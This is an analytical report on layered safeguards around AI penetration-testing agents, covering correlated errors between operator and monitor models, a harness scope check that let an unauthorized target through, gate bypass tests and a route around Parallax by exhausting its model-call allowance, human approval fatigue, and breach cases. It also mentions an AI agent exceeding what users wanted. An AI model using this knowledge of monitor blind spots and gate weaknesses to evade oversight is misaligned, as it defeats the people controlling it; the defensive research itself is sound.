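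The reply is convincing on the main point, but it leaves open whether a stricter development method would reduce joint failures, because nobody had compared two methods on the same problem. Lyu was still unpersuaded in 2005, when Cai, Lyu and Vouk called fault correlation "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their one small application.

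Their reply reports that a single program failed about 700 times per million inputs, while a majority vote of three failed about 40 times. They never concluded that a second or third version is useless. If the programs had failed independently, however, the vote would have failed only about once per million inputs. A security firm with three such checks would therefore be much safer than with one, but it would underestimate its failure rate by a factor of about 40 if it assumed that the checks failed independently.

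### The same experiment with AI programmers

A firm can now ask one AI model to write its address check and another to write its firewall rules, which costs far less than hiring two teams. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested whether using different models produces independent programs. They gave the 1986 specification to 23 models in five coding products and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no mistake on a million inputs.

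Among the other 21 programs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121 pairs the two programs came from different coding products. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

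Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. No group failed more than 419 times, whereas the worst single program failed 10,469 times. But the share with no failures rose only from 56 percent of programs to 68 percent of groups, because voting removed the unusual mistakes but not the ones that many programs shared. The experiment covers one specification, which has been public for four decades, so the models may have learned from the same published solutions.

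*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, with 224 programming problems and 12 models. When five programs voted, the share of problems solved without error rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30 percent of that possible gain. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt, so a firm that asks one model for a check in Python and a second model for a check in Rust should expect most of any benefit to come from the change of model.

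### When one model checks another

A *monitor*, such as XBOW's Guardian described above, is a model that reviews an operator's proposed actions and can object to them. If the operator wrongly treats the payment server as the shop's, the monitor helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten choices, the rate was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent by chance.

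Models from the same company agreed more, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller collection and 7 in the larger. A shared architecture added about 8 points in the larger collection. More accurate models also agreed more about their mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. This suggests that better models will not necessarily make more independent monitors. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date.

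*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. When models answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, because weaker models outvoted it on some questions.

A monitor's miss rate is how often it is wrong when the operator is wrong. These percentages do not translate directly into a miss rate, because they measure how often two models agree when both are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a server is in scope, there is only one wrong answer, so two mistaken models always agree, whatever the miss rate.

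*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that comes closer. Each model answers a question five times, which gives 25 pairings for any two models. The measure is the number of pairings in which both models gave the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one was wrong. If the operator is wrong in two of its five answers and the monitor in three, always with the same wrong answer, then both are wrong in 2 × 3 = 6 pairings and both are right in 3 × 2 = 6. At least one is wrong in the other 25 − 6 = 19, so the measure is 6/19, or about 32 percent. A low figure can mean that the models give different wrong answers or that they rarely err on the same question, and both are useful in a monitor. The measure still treats the two models alike, while a firm mainly needs to know how well the monitor handles the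 operator's mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also ran a test that resembles monitoring, in which one model graded the others using its own answers as the answer key. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This effect tended to be larger for models from its own company. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. Similarly, a monitor that misreads the scope could approve the operator's forbidden actions and block some permitted ones.

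A monitor built on the operator's own model is therefore the weakest choice, and one built on another company's model is better but far from independent. A firm should measure the monitor's miss rate on mistakes the operator has actually made, because the rate on a general set of bad requests will probably be lower. Giving the monitor different information, such as the ownership lookup described earlier, may help more than giving it different training.

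Unlike a quiz, a gate can also deny an action if any one monitor objects. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions, which suggests that a single objection would often be correct. But each model was wrong on at least 9.5 percent of the questions, so a gate that required 15 approvals would block much legitimate work. None of these studies tested whether models could judge if a break-in was in scope, and their results on exam questions may not carry over.

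### A signed scope in a penetration-testing harness

The address check is easier to test than a monitor because it should give the same answer every time. In the September 2026 study of the NeuroSploit harness discussed earlier, Dos Santos tested the harness's permission system without involving an AI model. The system uses a signed token with ten fields.

| Field | What it would contain in the web-shop test |
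|---|---|
| Issuer | The identifier of the shop's key |
| Audience | The one copy of the harness that may use the token |
| Engagement | The identifier of this particular test |
| Operator | The identifier of the operator |
| Scope | The shop's host names, address ranges and web-address prefixes |
| Ceiling | The most intrusive kind of action and the highest risk allowed |
| Environment | The kind of system that the tester may work on |
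| Not before | The start of the test |
| Expiry | The end of the test |
| Nonce | A one-time number that guards against reuse of the token |

For an action *a* on a target *t*, the harness should proceed only if every part of this rule holds:

signature valid ∧ start ≤ now ≤ expiry ∧ nonce fresh ∧ audience = this harness ∧ (*t*, *a*) ⊑ token ∧ (*t*, *a*) ⊑ local configuration

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊑ means "within". The rule is a two-set version of the intersection described earlier, since both the client's token and the firm's configuration must allow the action.

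Dos Santos reports six cases, the last of which is the failure already described.

| Case | Expected result | What the harness did |
|---|---|---|
| Valid token | Accept | Accepted it and displayed the grant |
| Altered token | Refuse | Refused it because the signature did not match |
| Token signed with the wrong key | Refuse | Refused it |
| Expired token | Refuse | Flagged it as expired |
| Local configuration lists a host outside the grant | Drop the host | Dropped it from the list of permitted hosts |
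| Main target of the test lies outside the grant | Refuse | Carried out reconnaissance on the target |

Dos Santos reports that the first five behaved as specified, though the account describes the expired token as "flagged", which is weaker than "refused". In the sixth, the code that starts a test never checked the list of permitted hosts. The fix is a small change that makes the code check the main target before doing anything else, and dos Santos says the project should make it first.

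In the sixth case, the most useful result in the study, the signature, the token and the list of hosts all worked, but the harness still approached a system nobody had authorized. Someone reading the log would have found an approval instead of a warning. In the web-shop test, a typing mistake in the main target could have the same effect, and only a separate layer such as the firewall would stop the traffic.

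Dos Santos, who discloses as a competing interest that he wrote NeuroSploit, rated its authorization only partial and recommends that a second person repeat his ratings. He published the failure, which counts in his favour, but the six cases cover little of what the rule is meant to guarantee. None includes a redirect, so the web shop's original problem remains untested, and none tests a reused nonce or a token meant for another harness. The earlier run of 245 agents against a practice site saved no token or action log, so it provides no evidence that the rule held during a full test. He has specified further experiments, including attacks on the scope check and runs with individual safeguards removed, but has not yet carried out the ones that need a live model.

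### Comparing places of enforcement

An instruction in the prompt, a check inside the tool, and a gate on a separate machine can each limit what an AI agent does. The fairest test of how much protection each provides would run the same attacks against the same agent under each arrangement. Two 2026 systems, Faramesh and Parallax, come with related experiments, but neither includes this comparison.

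*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a separate gate that issues a signed permit for each approved action. The executor carries out an action only with a permit for that exact action. Fatmi tested three ways around the gate: calling a tool directly, reaching it through other software and reusing an old permit. Each failed in all 10,000 attempts. All 50,000 attempts to use a permit issued under an outdated policy also failed. When Fatmi made the gate time out or triggered its stop switch, it denied or deferred all 200 requests. A typical decision took about 2 milliseconds.

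Fatmi's coverage figures are hard to reconcile with these results. He defines *coverage* as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid permit, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation and 0.9987 with bypass attempts. Read literally, this means 7 to 13 of every 10,000 attempts executed without a valid permit. He attributes the shortfall to deliberately malformed requests, injected faults and test probes that never received a permit, so the figures may also include attempts that were refused.

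The tests also depend on an executor that requires a permit. As with macaroons, the payment server would be protected only if all of the tester's traffic had to pass through such an executor. Fatmi works for the company that makes Faramesh and ran everything on a single computer. His results show that the permit mechanism can work as designed, but he reports no tests of a prompt or a tool check under the same attacks.

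In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) set out to compare a system with no protection, one with safety instructions in the prompt, and one with a separate gate. In early trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every attack in every arrangement, so the results could not distinguish between the arrangements. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, readily proposed harmful actions in a brief manual test.

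Fokou therefore removed the agent from the main experiment and sent 280 harmful actions straight to the gate, as a fully compromised agent might. This tests the gate well because the result does not depend on a model's good behaviour, but it also removes the prompt from the comparison. Fokou concludes that instructions give zero protection once the model is compromised, but he did not measure this; it follows from his definition of a compromised model. The DelegateGuard study described earlier is better evidence because its models did propose the attacks that the outside monitor blocked.

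The Parallax gate checks actions in four stages. Fixed policy rules come first. Next, a set of 37 patterns and a small language model trained to recognize malicious instructions examine the action in parallel. A larger model that cannot see the conversation then judges the doubtful cases and passes the hardest to a person. Fokou simulated this person's answers. In the default configuration, the small model skips seven kinds of action, such as writing files and sending email, because it raises too many false alarms about them.

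| Configuration | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

Comparing the rows is the closest either study comes to testing the removal of one layer. Applying the small model to everything stopped three more attacks. The small model also blocked 14 of the 50 legitimate actions, and the larger model blocked another four, apparently because its judgments vary from run to run. If this combined rate of 36 percent held in a security test with 500 legitimate actions, the gate would wrongly stop 180 of them. Most firms would choose the default and look for another way to stop the remaining three attacks. The default blocked no legitimate actions, but its true rate of wrongful blocks may not be zero, since a gate with a 5 percent rate would still block none in a test of 50 about one time in 13.

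Fokou also reports that the policy rules stopped 43 attacks, the patterns and small model 163, the larger model 73 and the person one. These counts add up to 280, but the default configuration blocked only 277, so they probably describe the maximum-security configuration.

The counts do not show how much protection each stage adds. An attack that the first stage blocks never reaches the third, so nobody knows how many of the 206 attacks stopped early would also have been caught by the larger model. Fokou argues that the gate remains safe with only its first two stages, because they stopped 74 percent of the attacks. Whether the gate stopped the other 26 percent would then depend on what it does when the larger model is unavailable. The model can become unavailable in ordinary use, because by default the gate consults it at most 100 times a day and afterwards relies on the earlier stages,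 and an attacker could use up that allowance before attacking.

### What laboratory tests cannot show

Fokou's early tests found gaps in the policy, including unprotected password files. He closed them and added 17 patterns before recording the final results. This was sensible engineering, but it means the final score partly measures how well the rules fit attacks he had already seen. A real adversary would change the attacks until one got past the rules. Because the Parallax code is public, an attacker could do this on their own computer without triggering an alarm at the target.

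Dos Santos's list of tricks has the same limit. Passing its tests would show that the harness stops those tricks, but an agent looking for another route to the payment server might invent a new one. In a better test, paid experts or a capable agent would spend several weeks trying to get past the layers while the defenders repaired what they could. Even then, failing to find a way through would prove little, as Anderson warned about test teams in 1972.

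Tests also cannot establish very low failure rates. If 280 randomly chosen attacks all fail, a firm can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1.1 percent of such attacks would succeed. To support the rate of one in 10,000 that the product rule gave for four layers, it would need about 30,000 attacks without a success. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the far lower rates that life-critical software requires. Security work rarely needs such rates, but even modest rates are difficult to establish when an attacker chooses the hard cases.

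The most useful missing measurement is each layer's verdict on every request, including requests that an earlier layer had already denied. This would be easy to record during a test while the gate continued to enforce the denials. The firm could then count how often the firewall would have missed what the harness missed, or how often a monitor approved the operator's own mistakes. Parallax could have produced such a record from the same 280 attacks. Without one, a firm can report how well its layers worked together during the test, but it can't tell which of them it could safely remove.

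## People as a layer: studies of approval and double-checking

The calculations for dual authorization assumed that each approver approves one bad request in ten and makes mistakes independently of the others. Research on people suggests that both assumptions are optimistic. In some studies, researchers plant errors and count how many of those errors people catch. Other studies use records of ordinary work, which show how often people approve or check things but seldom how many bad cases they miss.

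### Two people at the same screen

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid even though better information is available. Someone who approves an agent's request based on the agent's own description could make either error.

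In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person helps and found that crews and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error. Skitka's *Automation*, a research report for NASA, gives the figures for an experiment of the same design, in which 96 students worked in pairs and 48 worked alone. They flew a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and an automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

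On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 percent) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54 percent). Having a second person did not significantly change either number. If two people each miss 31 percent of the unannounced events, and their errors are independent, both should miss only about 10 percent.

The experiment leaves open the possibility that a second person helps. The co-pilots were students who could not press the buttons and had to solve multiplication problems while they watched. With 48 crews of each size, a small benefit could also have gone undetected. But many approval arrangements have the same weaknesses, since the second reviewer usually has other work and looks at the same screen as the first.

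Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction reliably reduced their errors. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omissions. A banner that asks approvers to review carefully will therefore probably achieve little.

Another experiment in the same report shows how people come to depend on an aid. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. The aid was usually right, so it still improved their performance over the whole session, and it made them worse only at the events where they were supposed to be the backup.

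Skitka also asked 70 students to imagine that a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. This time the students saw both readings and the reliability of each, and they showed no overall preference for the computer. Most followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that people make these errors because they fail to look at the other evidence, which suggests putting that evidence where an approver will see it.

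### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used a second checker for decades, especially for high-risk drugs. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by asking "This is five milligrams, isn't it?"

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports an observational study at a children's hospital, where observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses.

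| What the nurses did when policy required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

For these doses, the odds of an error with double-checking were 0.89 times the odds without it, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.21, so the study found no clear benefit. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The 36 independent checks are too few to show whether independent checking works.

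When policy let nurses choose whether to double-check, the odds of an error were 0.71 times as high with a double-check as without one. People may check more attentively when they see a reason to. More careful nurses may also have been more likely to ask for a second check, and an observational study cannot easily separate the two explanations.

Systematic reviews have not settled whether double-checking reduces medication errors. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found too little evidence to support or refute the practice. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found 13 studies, of which only three were of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy.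 Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, defends the judicious use of independent checks. NursingCenter's *A Literature Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019) adds that only seven of the 13 studies reviewed tested for a link between double-checking and errors. The defenders are right that nobody has shown independent checks to fail. But hospitals that require double-checks seem to get mostly primed ones, and the case for those is weak.

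*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did, a 29 percent reduction. If the second nurse had independently caught nine in ten of the errors the first nurse missed, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3.

Part of the problem is that people disagree about what the second signature means. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* describes an English hospital trust where, under the policy, the second person was meant to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses thought the signature covered only the contents of the bag or syringe. A colleague's approval in a security test could be just as ambiguous, because it might mean that the exploit is safe to run or that the server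 is in scope.

Even a clear list of checks may go unused. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise, hospital staff completed a median of one of seven double-check items. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles, and notes that a documented check was not necessarily independent. Similarly, a log with two names beside each break-in does not establish that the second person checked independently.

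### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Companies that make AI agents have records of millions of small approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, and notes that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents.

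The approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer catches bad requests, because most requests may be sound. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad. If she rejects all 20, plus ten sound ones by mistake, she approves 97 percent. A colleague who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97 percent, but lets about 19 of the 20 bad requests through.

The figure for plans is no more conclusive, since users may reject a plan because they want a different design. Other records show more clearly that people want fewer interruptions. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have either used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners reported that how closely they watch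 an agent depends partly on how much time they have and how tired they are. None of these findings measures how many bad requests got through, which would require deliberately planting some.

### Experiments with planted requests

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) blocked it.

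About 17 percent of testers blocked the command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Psychologists call this *habituation*, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. Anthropic does not state whether it assigned the timing at random, so testers who saw the command late may have differed in other ways. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on warnings, which points in the same direction. People tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate, and a warning's design strongly affects whether it works.

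The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. The experiment is still unusually informative because Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that approves or blocks actions in auto mode, so the table has both the testers' and the classifier's verdicts on every command. Tests of layered software gates rarely report this. Some of the table's entries were calculated by subtraction from the published counts.

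| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have blocked about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Adding a person to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943 and caused more than a thousand interruptions.

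A firm shouldn't conclude that a classifier can replace the approver in security work. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. A security tester's actions are dangerous by design, so the main question is whether someone entitled to consent to them has done so.

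Hossain and colleagues studied how much the approval prompt affects the approver's decisions. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

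| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

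Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated fall of 7.9 percentage points is uncertain, with a range from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, the last two versions did equally badly: people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each.

The volunteers in this experiment did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe and they soon learned to expect them. An approver in a real security test may see one unsafe request in a week. That is closer to Anthropic's setup, so a firm should not rely on the volunteers' lower error rates.

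### How many requests one person can read

Suppose the firm's agents make 600 requests a day that need approval, and a proper review takes two minutes. The reviews take

600 × 2 = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours

which is a full day's work for two and a half people. A lone reviewer with an eight-hour day has 48 seconds per request and no breaks. Hossain's volunteers took nearly 40 seconds to judge an office task with its history, and they made 12 decisions, not 600.

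The usual remedy is to have people review only actions that are irreversible or exceed limits agreed in advance. The client could let the agents scan its servers and use test accounts without asking, up to a certain volume of traffic. If 25 of the 600 requests are irreversible and 20 exceed the limits, including 5 that are also irreversible, the reviewer sees 40. These take 80 minutes at two minutes each, or four hours at six minutes each. The gate should deny requests outside the client's scope outright, so they should not reach the reviewer.

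This makes the test safer only if the gate sorts the requests well enough. Suppose six of the 600 are bad, and a hurried reviewer who sees everything approves half of the bad ones, so three get through. If the gate sends five of the six to an unhurried reviewer who approves one bad request in ten, the one it missed gets through along with an expected 0.5 of the five, for a total of 1.5. If the gate recognizes only three of the six, the expected total is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3, slightly more than before.

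The sorting rule needs a broad definition of "irreversible." Reading customer records changes nothing on the server, but nobody can undo it. The gate also has to keep a record of earlier steps, or it will let the file of invoice rows through.

Sandboxing can also reduce the number of approvals, since a confined command can do less harm. Anthropic describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. For a penetration tester, it would help more while the agent writes and analyses code than during an attack, which nearly always needs the network.

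People do not necessarily judge actions better when they are asked to approve fewer of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants decided on every action. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants with rules approved 66.8 percent of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 percent among those who decided on every action.

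Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed the decision. The two approval rates are not perfectly comparable, because people who chose "never" did not see those prompts, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later. Some of the approvals were also reasonable. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which the user was entitled to allow. An approver at a security firm may not extend the scope in this way, so the client should settle as many limits as possible before the test.

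Defenders face the same shortage of reviewers when automated detectors raise more alarms than people can read. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models an AI system that passes some of its alerts to a human analyst and acts on the rest automatically. All the results below come from simulations with invented detectors and an analyst assumed to confirm 90 percent of real attacks and 5 percent of false alarms.

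| Share of alerts a person reviews | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Suppose acting on an alert means disconnecting a machine, and 20 of 1,000 events are attacks, the proportion the model assumes. Moving from 12 percent review to full review would prevent about 117 needless disconnections but miss about two more attacks. A web shop in the middle of a sale might well accept that trade-off.

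Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review is between none and all, but their formulas don't establish this. Both rates change linearly with the share of alerts reviewed, so if every missed attack, false alarm and review carries a fixed penalty, the total penalty is always lowest at one of the two extremes. A middle value could be best if analysts became less accurate as their workload grew, as Anthropic's testers apparently did, but the model keeps accuracy constant. It also selects alerts for review at random, although the design is meant to put the most important first.

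By default, the model acts on anything nobody reviews, so each review risks losing a correct response. That default is wrong for an attacking agent. A gate around a penetration tester should fail closed, blocking any action nobody has reviewed, so that a shortage of reviewers only delays the test.

### What makes an approval real

An approver adds a layer only if they can check facts that the operator and the other layers might have got wrong. The approval prompt should therefore show the target and exact command from the gate's own record, beside the signed scope and the server's registered owner. The agent's explanation can come after the approver has made a first judgment. When two people must approve, each should answer before seeing the other's verdict, so that the first doesn't influence the second. Separate answers are still not enough if both people rely on the same corrupted display,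 as the signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit did in 2025.

Even a display with trustworthy data can mislead by leaving things out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to supply the consequence statements, and it detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. An approver who relies on such statements will tend to miss the other 11 too, so the underlying events should be one click away.

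Approvers also need time, so a firm can limit how many requests each person handles before a break. The fall from 17 to 5 percent suggests that 50 prompts in a row may already be too many, though the right limit will vary with the work. If the firm already plants test requests to measure its reviewers' error rates, it can use the same records to check whether people catch fewer of them as a shift goes on.

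An approver's power to refuse is harder to measure. Participants in all these experiments could click "deny" without annoying a client or missing a deadline, so the results are weak evidence of how approvers behave under pressure. A firm that records only how quickly people clear the queue gives them a reason to approve. It would do better to let a refusal stand until someone outside the testing team has reviewed it, and not to send the request to another approver in the meantime.

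Finally, the agent has to wait for the approver's answer before it acts. Someone who reads a notice after the agent has broken into a server may be able to limit the damage but can't prevent it. The gate should hold the exact command the approver saw and require new approval if any part of it changes, including the address the server's name points to. For urgent defensive work, such as cutting off a machine that is sending out customer records, the client can approve a short, reversible disconnection in advance and have a person decide within minutes whether to extend it.

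## When layers around human operators failed

Reports of real failures show things that experiments can't, such as how an organization comes to leave a security camera broken for six months. But people investigate when something goes wrong, not when a second guard notices the problem in time. Case reports therefore give no failure rates, and four cases cannot show which kind of failure is most common. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes missed warnings look more obvious than they were at the time. Some witnesses, including two testers who sued a county and an exchange that lost its customers' money, have interests of their own.

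### A courthouse in Iowa

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computer systems and buildings. In the early hours of 11 September, sheriff's officers in Dallas County arrested two Coalfire testers, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, inside the closed county courthouse. The men had written permission from the judicial branch. KrebsOnSecurity reported that they went to jail on burglary charges, with bail of $100,000.

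The judicial branch had authority over the courts but not over the building, and nobody had told county officials about a test. Counties own and protect the courthouses and provide space in them for the state's courts, according to the Associated Press (2019). The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), a record of a hearing three weeks after the arrests, adds that other county offices shared the Dallas County courthouse and that the sheriff was responsible for its security.

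Two disputes became confused with each other. One was about what the judicial branch had permitted. Its officials told the senators that they had expected testers to sit down at an unattended desk or follow an employee through a staff door, not to enter at night. The contract required the branch's approval for tests outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the officials knew of no request for it. But the contract also allowed lockpicking, and it excluded parts of the state's Judicial Building but no part of a county courthouse. The Associated Press observed that the contract seemed to outline plans for breaking into the courthouses. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the branch had authorized physical tests at five locations.

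The other dispute was whether the branch could give such permission at all. Even a clear contract would not have settled this, because the county had not signed it. Under the intersection rule, the work also needed the county's permission, and the county had given none.

The test had a written scope, a separate approval for night work, and a client whom the police could telephone, but all three safeguards depended on the judicial branch. Diaz (2026) says in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, a statement from the testers' lawyer, that six law enforcement officials had told the men they were free to go. A judicial branch employee also asked the sheriff, Chad Leonard, to release them. A call to the client can confirm that it hired the testers, but not that it had the right to let them into someone else's building.

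The safeguards also relied on the same old document. Coalfire had drafted the 2019 contract from the papers for a similar job in 2015, and the branch's lawyers had not reviewed it. In 2015, somebody had told Coalfire that the branch did not control the courthouses, but the officials conceded that nobody may have repeated this in 2019.

The sheriff's office was the one layer independent of the contract, and it stopped the test. Leonard then warned the other county sheriffs, and his counterpart in Polk County investigated and found physical damage there. The testers had already been inside the Polk County Courthouse and the Judicial Building undetected. The sheriff's office worked as a safeguard for the county's authority, but this was a dangerous way to discover a mistake in a contract, since deputies who answer an alarm assume that they may meet criminals.

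Prosecutors reduced the charges to misdemeanor trespass by the end of October 2019 and dropped them on 30 January 2020. The men later sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, according to Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*. On 21 January 2026 they settled for $600,000. They say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized, but it is a payment for dropping the lawsuit, so it does not decide who may permit a night-time entry to a county courthouse.

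The judicial branch suspended its work with Coalfire and hired an outside law firm, which found the contract ambiguous and the branch's management of it weak, according to a later Associated Press (2019) report. The chief justice then issued new rules for security tests (KGLO, *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*). The two testers, who had not written the contract, bore most of the consequences. *It's "completely ridiculous" that pentesters are still facing criminal charges in Iowa* (Dissent, 2019) warned that governments would have trouble hiring testers if this continued. The simplest remedy is to require a signature from whoever owns or guards each building before a physical test begins.

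### An administrator at the National Security Agency

Unlike De Mercurio and Wynn, who believed they had permission, Edward Snowden knew he did not. He was a contractor who administered computer systems for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, and in 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. An August 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General puts the number he took at about 1.5 million.

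Administrators had authority to maintain, configure and operate the agency's computers, but not to take documents away. However, someone who maintains a system usually has much of the access needed to copy what is on it. The agency had rules about who could hold this *privileged access* and who could move files on removable media such as memory sticks. Both rules depended on lists kept by hand. The list of people allowed to move files became corrupted in the months before the leak, and the agency later could not produce the spreadsheet it had used to count privileged users. It did not know how many people had either permission, so it could not have checked whether each of them needed it.

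General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, responded with what he called a two-man rule. LXer, a technology news site, reported that an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and that the agency had some 15,000 sites to change. The rule suits the problem because the second person can watch the action itself instead of reading a request about it, but it also takes up a second administrator's time.

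The Defense Department's auditors examined a narrower measure, which required two people for access to data centres and machine rooms. This does little about an administrator who logs in from another building. The measure was one of 40 the agency adopted after the leak. In June 2015 the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The auditors chose seven that they considered higher-risk.

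| Measure | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| Write a new model for system administration | Effective |
| Count the system administrators | Effective |
| Require two people in data centres and machine rooms | Partly carried out |
| Add a second login check for administrators | Partly carried out |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
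| Reduce the number of people who may move files | Not effective |

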